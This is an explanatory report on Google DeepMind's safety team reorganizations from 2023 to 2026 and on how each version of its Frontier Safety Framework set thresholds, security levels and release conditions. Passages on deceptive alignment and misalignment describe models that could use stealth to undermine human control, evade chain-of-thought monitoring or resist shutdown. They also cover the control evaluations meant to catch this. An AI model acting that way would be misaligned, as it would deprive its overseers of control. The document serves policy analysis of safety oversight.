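# Google DeepMind's Safety Reorganizations and Its Frontier Safety Framework, 2023–2026

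## The framework and the groups at Google that work on AI safety

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Google created it in 2023 by merging two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Since May 2024 the laboratory has published a Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting whether its most capable models could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack, and for deciding what must happen before it releases them. Several groups inside Google write the rules, run the tests and review the results. Over the same period, Google has merged and moved these groups and changed their leaders. The biggest changes came in August and September 2026, when the laboratory got a new head and a team of about 90 people who test models for risks moved from the laboratory to global affairs, the division that handles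 Google's lobbying and public policy.

Documents of this type are generally called frontier safety frameworks or policies, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before Google did, as the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, ideally before any of its models has them, tests new models for those abilities, and states what protections it would want if a model had them. This sets the standard before a launch date approaches, and lets people inside and outside the company compare what the developer did with what it wrote.

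### From threshold to release decision

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, which have followed one another at intervals of roughly seven to nine months.

| Version | Published | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the text of version 3.1, defines its central term, the Critical Capability Level (CCL), as a level of ability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to such harm, then the minimum set of abilities the model would need. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it gives people with low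 to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google has also set CCLs for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of beliefs and behavior, and machine learning research, where the worry is that AI development could outpace society's ability to manage it.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but not severe harm. One TCL concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The glossary does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money, so deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgment.

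Google looks for these abilities with early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a threshold. Testers build them around specific threat scenarios. They also try to give the model the surrounding software and computing time that a determined user would add, because a model tested alone can look weaker than the systems people build on it. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it finds a gain in ability large enough to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

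Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL because a model may reach the CCL between full assessments. When a model crosses the threshold, Google must examine how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of added protections, though Google may simply move the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant.

Google's deployment mitigations limit what users can get out of a model in service. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, and fixing the ways users get around its safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief who had them could remove the safeguards. Google grades this protection in security levels that follow a scale from the research institute RAND. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation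 CCLs, it recommends level 2+, Google's own extension of RAND's level 2 that adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google can still proceed below the recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

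Once protections are in place, Google assesses the remaining risk. For a model that has reached a CCL, the assessment must include a safety case, which the glossary describes as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google can release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. For machine learning research and misalignment, Google requires the same approval for high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's own security infrastructure. A model below every threshold does not need a safety case.

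Version 3.1 does not name a committee or officer that performs this function. Its governance section is one short paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google's February 2026 *Progress Report* says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. That forum is the obvious candidate for the unnamed "function", but the framework does not say so.

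### The groups before August 2026

No organization chart of this work is public, so reporting lines have to be inferred from titles, bylines and credits, which leave gaps. The reporting line is clear at the top. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and began reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

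The research group closest to the framework belonged to Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organization, which Anca Dragan led. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), one part of the organization handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models, and another studied how to align models with a range of values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety and Alignment team, also part of the organization, worked on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Within that team, a Frontier Safety group developed the framework and tested models for dangerous abilities. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote with some pride that a small team had led the strategy for all of Google.

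Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that frontier safety was now "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". Their own team still assessed risks and built the tests for a model's ability to evade oversight. It also contributed to mitigations, though less centrally. Partner teams supplied the research on manipulation and cyberattacks that was used in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, name Rohin Shah as the team's leader. In 2024 the team was under Dragan's organization, and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, was its "executive sponsor". An executive sponsor is not necessarily a manager, so it is unclear whom Dragan reported to.

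The AI responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, was also part of Google DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the fullest description of its duties. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The risk testing clearly falls within the framework. The chatbot research belongs mostly to Google's wider responsibility work, although research on manipulation could fall under both.

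King's position before the move is only partly documented. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page gives King's title as vice president for responsibility and names King as co-chair, with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, of the Responsibility and Safety Council. This internal body reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that Ibrahim's job already had a strong focus on building AI responsibly in June 2023. These facts are consistent with King reporting to Hassabis through Ibrahim, but co-chairing a council with Ibrahim does not prove it.

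Google DeepMind's security and privacy staff work on the parts of the framework that concern theft and misuse. The laboratory says it invests in limiting misuse of deployed models and in threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how, to find the capability thresholds that call for stronger security. Google's company-wide security teams also contribute. Shah and Farquhar describe building monitoring systems with these teams and fitting the systems to the AI agents that Google uses internally. Google (2025) told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, that an AI Red Team simulates attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

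Trust and Safety is a central Google function outside Google DeepMind. Its vice president, Laurie Richardson, signed the foreword to the February 2026 progress report. In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google had moved some responsibility teams into Trust and Safety and was investing more in its AI testing. Much of Google's central testing concerns harms outside the framework, such as content that endangers children. The Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks Google's systems to expose such failures, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google limits the framework to severe risks and, since version 3.1, significant ones.

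Global affairs, also a central division, handles public policy, lobbying and legal matters. Version 3.1 states no role for it in testing or approving models, though the legal and compliance reviews in the governance paragraph could involve it. The division became directly relevant to the framework when Google decided to transfer King's team there. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

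The framework credits people from different divisions. Google DeepMind (2025) credited version 2.0 to five people working "under the leadership of" nine others, including Hassabis, Dragan and King. Dragan and King also signed Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of version 3.0, with Four Flynn.

### Why a reporting line could matter

A safety policy depends on the people who draft it, test models against it and can delay a release, and a manager can influence each of them. Drafters decide what counts as a threshold, and they may favor rules that are easy to satisfy if they report to executives responsible for launches, or write with regulators in mind if they report to a policy department. Testers need early access to models and to the engineers who know them. Members of King's team feared losing that access, and some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind.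 Google refused those requests, Blueprint for Free Speech reports, and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their work on model safety.

The framework leaves individuals the most discretion in the decision to release a model. In version 3.1, Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and calls for mitigations that balance safety with innovation. Two conscientious officials could read the same safety case and decide differently, and an official whose superior is also responsible for the launch date has a reason to favor release.

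Google's management has treated where teams sit as important. In a 2024 memo, Pichai announced that Google Research's Responsible AI teams would join the laboratory to bring them closer to the people who build the models. If proximity helped in 2024, distance could matter in 2026. Shah has also described the team's bottleneck as getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organization, more than working out what the measures should be, according to a summary of an interview by the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

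There are also good reasons to expect little effect. The framework applies to all of Google, and no single manager could produce it. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, stressed that publication took extensive work with stakeholders across the company, rather than "a quick approval from Demis and Shane". Shah was recruiting at the time and had reason to present the company's commitment as broad, but the mixed credits on version 2.0 support the description. The framework could therefore survive the transfer of one of its many owners. Because version 3.1 names no deciding body, Google can also rearrange its safety groups without changing the document.

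An unchanged text is therefore weak evidence of unchanged practice. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan conceded in 2024 that the first version contained no commitments, and argued that doing the work is what counts. Assessing Google's reorganizations therefore requires checking whether the framework's text or its use changed after a datable change in people or structure, and whether evidence links the two. A change in text might be a new threshold or a weaker condition for release. A change in use might be a missing evaluation, a late report or a release without the required safety case. Evidence of a link could be an internal message, an account from someone involved, or a revision that makes a change that a newly appointed leader had asked for.

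Google revised the framework three times in 23 months while it kept rearranging its safety groups, so a revision could easily follow a reorganization by chance. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. Google also has other reasons to revise the framework, including advancing models, new laws and rivals' policies, and in version 3.1 it commits to a review at least once a year. The largest reorganization, in August and September 2026, cannot explain anything in the four published versions, because version 3.1 appeared almost four months before Hassabis handed over the laboratory. Any effect the reorganization has had would have to appear in how Google tests and releases models.

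## What versions 1.0 and 2.0 required

Google presented version 1.0 of the framework, published in May 2024, as preparation for models it had not yet built. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models" and that Google aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google attached specific protections to specific thresholds for the first time and made the public release of a dangerous model conditional on an internal review. It also dropped its testing interval, softened its language on pausing, and warned that its adoption of the rules might depend on what other developers did.

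### The thresholds and tests in version 1.0

Google DeepMind already derived CCLs by the method it uses in version 3.1. In biosecurity, for example, it reasoned that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts, who do not know how harmful the agents are or how to acquire and misuse them. A model could remove that obstacle by suggesting a plausible attack or giving detailed instructions, so Google DeepMind set a CCL at the point where a model significantly helps a non-expert develop such a threat. It set seven CCLs in four domains and called the analyses behind them preliminary.

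| Domain | A model reaches the threshold in version 1.0 if it can... |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity (amateurs) | significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity (experts) | significantly help an expert develop new biological threats that could cause a very severe incident |
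| Cybersecurity (autonomy) | fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations |
| Cybersecurity (enablement) | enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning research, level 1 | significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research, level 2 | fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

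All seven thresholds concern misuse. Even for autonomy, Google was worried about people misusing a model that can copy itself, not about a model escaping on its own. It listed misaligned AI as a possible later addition, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which it was already testing models for.

Google aimed to evaluate its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. By Google's rough estimate, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

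To match this interval, Google wanted evaluations that would flag a model while it was still a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a CCL. If a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute, the tests would have to flag it at 10 units or more. They could miss it at 9 units, because Google would test again at 54, still below the CCL. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. Testers must also recognize a point well below a threshold that no model has yet reached, and Google did not explain in version 1.0 how they would do that.

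### How far version 1.0 bound Google

The firmest provision in version 1.0 covers a model that triggers a warning before suitable protections are ready. In that case, Google wrote, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The alternative to a pause could be as little as a more precise evaluation. Either way, Google was supposed to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model with CCL-level abilities was deployed without appropriate safeguards.

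Google weakened this promise by not specifying which protections were appropriate. Version 1.0 contains a scale of five security levels, from ordinary industry practice to specialized hardware that keeps even employees away from the weights. A second scale has four levels of deployment safeguards, the highest of which would prevent anyone from using the dangerous ability. Google did not assign any of these levels to any CCL and left that to future "mitigation plans", so outsiders could not have told whether it had kept its promise.

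Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices, raised this objection within days in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024). Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit", Stein-Perlman observed. Stein-Perlman also argued that the document was too imprecise to commit to, because Google had not linked test results to particular protections. Stein-Perlman found the testing plans reasonable and the domains well chosen, but thought most of the thresholds were high, since a model that reached any of six of the seven would be a very big deal even in ordinary terms.

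A Google DeepMind employee, presumably Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post (another commenter calls the employee "Rohin"). The employee did not dispute the lack of commitments, but wrote that the company preferred to "try it out for a while and iron out any issues" because the science was young. Google was also running tests without any formal commitment and had published results for Gemini 1.5. That is a reasonable defense of Google's conduct in 2024, but without commitments, outsiders had no way to hold the company to anything if its conduct changed.

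### How the thresholds changed in version 2.0

Google DeepMind kept the number of thresholds at seven in version 2.0, with five for misuse and two for deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It widened the biosecurity domain to cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and removed the autonomy domain.

| A model reaches the threshold in version 2.0 if it can... | Recommended protection | Change from version 1.0 |
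|---|---|---|
| significantly help a low-resourced actor cause a mass casualty event with CBRN weapons | RAND security level 2 | Stronger on types of weapon, weaker on experts |
| drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly protected organizations | RAND security level 2 | Slightly stronger |
| cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more | RAND security level 2 | More measurable, but not clearly stronger or weaker |
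| substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | RAND security level 3 | Mostly wording |
| fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | RAND security level 4 | Stronger |
| reason and act stealthily enough that, without added safeguards, it might undermine human control | Automated monitoring | New |
| do so even when its outputs are monitored | None yet | New |

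The clearest loss in version 2.0 is the biosecurity threshold for experts. Google had included it in version 1.0 because a very small number of biological agents could do harm "of an exceptional magnitude", and a model might help an expert find or enhance one. The CBRN threshold in version 2.0 covers only help to a "low-resourced actor". A model that was useless to amateurs but helped a well-funded team of virologists design a new pathogen would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Google did not give a reason for dropping the expert threshold.

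Google explained in a footnote why it had removed the autonomy threshold. It wrote that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such models did not call for heightened deployment safeguards. However, the old threshold concerned a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself, while the new ones concern its awareness of its situation and its ability to evade oversight. A model could be good at renting servers but poor at deception, so version 2.0 was somewhat weaker on autonomy, even though it added deceptive alignment, which version 1.0 did not cover.

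In cybersecurity, Google changed one threshold from full automation to a drastic reduction in cost. Full automation is only one example of such a reduction, so more models could meet the new threshold. For high-impact attacks, Google replaced the test of whether an amateur could carry out a severe attack with a tenfold reduction in cost compared with using 2024 AI tools. The fixed date makes this threshold more useful because it counts reductions that build up over several releases. If each new model cut costs fourfold compared with its predecessor, no single release would bring a tenfold reduction, but the second would bring the total reduction since 2024 to sixteenfold.

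The example for the lower machine learning research threshold changed from a threefold acceleration of algorithmic progress to a twofold acceleration of AI progress as a whole. The smaller number does not by itself make the threshold stricter. If better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of progress, tripling the contribution from algorithms while the other stays the same doubles the total, so both examples describe the same model. If algorithms account for less than half, the new threshold is harder to reach. The upper threshold did become stricter, because a model now reaches it by automating research at a "competitive cost" compared with people who use AI tools, rather than at "a fraction of human labor costs".

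### Security levels

Google answered part of Stein-Perlman's main criticism by recommending a security level for each misuse threshold. Assigning these levels strengthened the framework because readers could now compare Google's security with them.

The levels in version 2.0 were modest, though. Three of its five misuse thresholds call only for RAND level 2, while the first step above the status quo on Google's old scale was "Approximately RAND L3". Version 1.0 had not required any level for any threshold, so this was not strictly a reduction. Google had also switched from RAND's working paper to its final report and adopted the report's principles rather than its concrete measures.

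Google justified the lower levels for CBRN by arguing that the people such a model would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cybersecurity, it argued that better AI may also help defenders, which makes the net harm of a theft less clear, and that strict security slows innovation. The CBRN argument is incomplete because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, which would give amateurs access. Google itself acknowledged that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging".

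Google called these levels recommendations and wrote that they "may be adjusted", for example if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that had caused no demonstrable harm, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks. In a comment on the new version, Stein-Perlman called the levels "low". Google did not raise the level for misuse risks until version 3.1, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

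Stein-Perlman had assumed that Google's existing security was already at level 2 or 3 of the scale in version 1.0, and was disappointed to find it listed as level 0. The Google DeepMind employee answered that the scale left out many measures because Google already had them, including a program against insider threats and advanced red-teaming. In version 2.0, Google dropped the scale, which had been the only indication of where its own security stood, and wrote instead that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels.

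### Release, testing and pausing

The most important requirement that version 2.0 strengthens is the condition for release. For any model that reaches a misuse CCL, Google must develop safeguards and write a safety case for them. The model goes into general service "only after the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. After release, Google updates the safety case as it learns from red-teaming and revises its picture of the threats. Nothing in version 1.0 was as firm, since a safety case belonged to one of four deployment levels and no threshold required that level. Version 2.0 also names internal councils that could approve Google's response to a warning, which version 1.0 did not.

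The new procedure leaves out some of the old detail. At the version 1.0 deployment level it is based on, Google had planned to keep incidents below a number set in advance and to have a red team confirm before release that the safeguards met that target. Version 2.0 sets no such number, and its procedure mentions red-teaming by name only after release. Before release, it calls for "assurance evaluations" but doesn't specify them. Google also removed the highest level, complete prevention of access, explaining that the new process "extends naturally" to such cases. Applying one firm procedure to every misuse threshold probably outweighs this loss of detail.

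The release condition also applies only to "general availability", which means public release for production use without significant restrictions. It does not cover restricted releases or use inside Google. Stein-Perlman had asked in 2024 whether "deployment" included internal use, since a company could rely heavily on a dangerous model in its own AI research without selling access to it. The employee replied that the word meant external deployment, and that work on the machine learning thresholds would require thinking about internal use. Version 2.0 left the question of internal use unresolved. Google removed the old deployment level's provision for monitoring large-scale internal use, and had not yet added the requirement, found in version 3.1, to approve certain high-risk internal uses.

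Google weakened its statements on testing. It dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals and wrote that it would "intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly". It added that it would test models that might show an exceptional jump in ability, and might test more often if progress accelerated. Outsiders could have checked a three-month interval against release dates, at least roughly, which nobody can do with "regularly". There is still a case for flexibility, because a fixed multiple of effective compute can be a poor guide to when a model will gain a dangerous ability. The same passage also replaced a "pass" condition with an "alert threshold", but this changed only the wording.

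The provision on pausing changed from "would" to "may". If available protections were not sufficient, Google's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The requirement for an approved safety case largely makes up for this change for public release, but not during development. In version 1.0, Google said it would ensure that models did not reach a CCL without appropriate security, which implied stopping training if necessary. Version 2.0 has no equivalent commitment, so Google could continue to train a model past a CCL while its security was still below the recommended level.

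### Deceptive alignment

Version 1.0 mentioned misaligned AI only as a subject for future work. The Google DeepMind employee told Stein-Perlman that the framework covered misuse first because misuse seemed likely to appear earlier. Google addressed misaligned AI in version 2.0 but did not say how likely the danger was.

Both new thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the lower threshold when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without added safeguards. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting the model runs in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. As a safeguard, Google proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning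 it writes before answering, and looks for signs of such behavior in high-stakes uses.

Google planned to justify its confidence with one of two safety cases. At first, it would argue that the model was not capable of substantially undermining human control. Once that was no longer true, it would argue that the monitor could detect the model's attempts to do so. Testers would support the second argument with a control evaluation, a red-team exercise that checks whether the safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. Neither argument requires Google to know a model's goals, which are much harder to establish than its capabilities.

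A model reaches the upper threshold when neither argument holds, so Google defined that threshold by the failure of its own safeguard. The table of mitigations lists only "Future work" for such a model. That was an honest description of the science, but Google did not say it would stop developing or using such a model in the meantime.

The section strengthened the framework, because the earlier version had no thresholds or safeguards for this risk. Google used tentative language throughout, calling the section exploratory, describing it as "one possible approach" and writing that monitoring "may be applied". Stein-Perlman welcomed the inclusion of both monitoring and control evaluations.

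### Governments and other developers

In version 1.0, Google wrote that it was exploring policies on "alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" but did not say who they were. Stein-Perlman objected that there was no plan to publish test results or even to announce when a model crossed a threshold. Google strengthened the provision in version 2.0 by saying that it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" and that this might include facts about the model, test results and plans for reducing the risk.

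But the condition for sharing became narrower. Google had originally considered alerting others when a model met an evaluation threshold, before it reached a CCL. Under version 2.0, the model must have reached a CCL and pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google judged its safeguards adequate, it would have no reason under this provision to tell a government that it had built a model with dangerous abilities. Google also did not promise to inform the public, so that part of Stein-Perlman's criticism still applied.

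The plainest weakening in version 2.0 is its statement about other developers. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 contains no such condition. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the condition but does not state the condition itself. Security is a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a rival, Google's expensive defenses do little to protect the public.

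The argument about collective action is sound when several companies have similar models, but it does not apply when Google is ahead, since Google's safeguards may then be all that stops an attacker from gaining a new ability. Google did not make this distinction, and its statement that adoption might depend on others covered all "the protocols described in this Framework", including the release procedure. Other developers' laxity could therefore have excused Google from any part of its own rules. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the argument but removed the statement.

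### What remained discretionary

Stein-Perlman judged version 2.0 "not very commitment-y" overall, with the possible exception of the section on deployment safeguards. That exception makes sense, because the rule on safety cases is the only place where Google stated a condition it could clearly fail to meet. Most of the other provisions still use verbs such as "intend", "aim" and "may".

Google did not fix this in the next version. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework received 20 percent, slightly above the median of 18 percent but well below Anthropic's 34 percent and OpenAI's 33 percent. The researchers attributed Google's position just behind Meta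 partly to its framework's heavier reliance on discretionary phrasing. They scored only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and argued that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them. Version 2.0 only partly meets this standard. Its footnotes explain the removal of the autonomy domain and the new deployment procedure, but Google gave no reason for abandoning the testing interval or for replacing "would" with "may" in the pausing provision. Google's announcement presented three main updates, all of them additions or improvements, and the list of changes at the end of the document records only a corrected web link.

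## What versions 3.0 and 3.1 changed

Google did not publish a full list of changes with version 3.0 in September 2025, but version 3.1, from April 2026, ends with a log of six changes. In version 3.0, Google added a threshold for manipulation, extended its release condition to all external releases, and required safety cases for some uses of models inside the company. In version 3.1, it added the lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) and raised the security it recommends against misuse. Google also removed provisions without announcing it. For example, in version 3.0 it cut the last remaining sentence about pausing development, and in version 3.1 it cut the threshold for models that can evade monitoring.

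### Harmful manipulation

A model reaches the new CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Neither a single persuasive answer nor a shift in opinion that left people's behavior unchanged would be enough. Google does not list the contexts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include areas such as elections or investment decisions.

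Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, so the threshold covers people who exploit a persuasive model, not a model that manipulates users for its own ends. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new. It recommended only level 2 security, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society has other defenses. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but it may also be harder to trace to a model.

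Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that a Google DeepMind representative, when asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, described new tests that include studies with human participants. The answer addressed how to measure the danger, not how to protect against it. OpenAI, a main competitor, had removed persuasion from its own risk categories earlier in 2025, the same year Google added it.

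### Misalignment and use inside Google

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 also addressed misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. Axios put this part of the update in its headline, but no threshold in version 3.0 mentions resistance to shutdown or modification. Google kept the two instrumental reasoning thresholds from version 2.0 almost word for word and renamed the risk from deceptive alignment to misalignment.

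The misalignment section became weaker. Google now called it "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk of a model that reached either threshold. Version 3.0 described monitoring a model's chain of thought as "one possible mitigation", where version 2.0 had called it "an effective mitigation". Google also deleted the plan to support its safety cases with control evaluations.

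The main addition is in the section on machine learning research. Google had previously treated this domain as a form of misuse, in which a thief or hostile customer uses a model to build other dangerous models. Version 3.0 made it a separate domain that also covers misalignment. Google reasoned that a model good enough to speed up AI research may be better at undermining human control, and that companies will be tempted to deploy it more widely. Flynn and colleagues added that such models are likely to become part of how companies develop and deploy AI.

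For a model that reached one of the machine learning research CCLs, Google required an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before external release. Stein-Perlman had asked in 2024 whether the framework covered internal use, and in this domain it now covered large-scale internal deployment.

A change in wording makes the new rule harder to apply in time. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower research threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Since version 3.0, it reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to do so. That would most likely happen through wide use inside Google, but the safety case is supposed to come before such use. Alert thresholds could give earlier notice, and Google says it may also watch its own rate of progress for signs of acceleration. It considers this good evidence because it does not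 expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

### Stricter rules for testing and release

Version 3.0 also made two general rules firmer. In version 2.0, Google said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.0 tied a risk assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google would repeat the assessment for later versions with meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance, until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Outsiders can partly check this kind of rule because they can see when a model comes out.

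The release condition also became broader. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general availability, but since version 3.0 the requirement has covered external deployments generally. Google also gave automated evaluations and red-teaming as examples of how it would test its safeguards before release, where version 2.0 had mentioned only "assurance evaluations" without explaining the term. Updates to safety cases after release became more discretionary, because Google changed its statement that a safety case "will" change in response to monitoring to say that it "may".

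### What version 3.0 removed or loosened

Google deleted the sentence saying that its response to a warning might include putting deployment or development on hold. The new risk acceptance criteria partly replace it by making adequate security a condition for developing a model further once it has reached a misuse or machine learning research CCL. This suggests that Google would stop development if security were inadequate. But Google introduced the criteria with the words "if, for example", and did not say what would happen to a model that failed them. It also removed the requirement that a governance body approve the response plan, along with the names of the councils that could have done so.

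Version 3.0 also removed version 2.0's separate cybersecurity threshold for models that drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly protected organizations, keeping only the threshold for high-impact attacks. A model that let criminals automatically attack thousands of small businesses would have met the old threshold. Now it would meet the remaining threshold only if Google judged that it added expected harm at severe scale through high-impact attacks.

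Google also removed both numbers from its thresholds: the tenfold reduction in cost in the remaining cybersecurity threshold, and the doubling of the pace of AI progress given as an example in the lower research threshold. It changed the baseline for cyberattacks from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI. That makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because help that older models already gave now counts. Whether it is easier to reach overall depends on what Google means by "severe".

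The CBRN threshold now covers help to medium-resourced as well as low-resourced actors. Version 2.0 referred to a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event, but the threshold now depends on expected harm, which combines the probability of an attack with its size. Google must therefore estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed. A model could greatly increase one person's ability to kill and still add little expected harm if Google thinks hardly anyone would try.

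The new wording of the upper research threshold is ambiguous. A model used to reach the threshold by automating the whole process of AI research and development. Now it must automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI. The threshold is much easier to reach than before if "any" means that one team is enough, but little has changed if the model must be able to replace every such team.

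Flynn and colleagues said these revisions sharpened the definitions to single out the threats that need the most rigorous governance. That aim is reasonable, because a company that applies its most demanding procedure to minor risks will have less time for major ones. But the new definitions are less precise, because they no longer include a number that outsiders can compare with a test result.

### The lower tier in version 3.1

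The log for version 3.1 lists six changes. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) classifies three of them as editorial: more detail on the risk process, a description of governance and a glossary. The other three are the CBRN tier, the merger of misalignment with machine learning research, and the higher security level. Rijo also notes that the log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, although Google defines only one. Version 3.1 was still the latest in late September 2026.

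The CBRN TCL applies to the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the CCL, but to attacks that could cause significant rather than severe harm. When a model reaches the TCL, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and obtain internal approval before external release, but it does not have to write a safety case. Google DeepMind recommends no security level for the TCL and sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN.

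The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. It is defined almost identically to the lower misalignment threshold in version 3.0, but Google must now assess the misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. If Google finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it "will" add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring; the wording in version 3.0 was "may".

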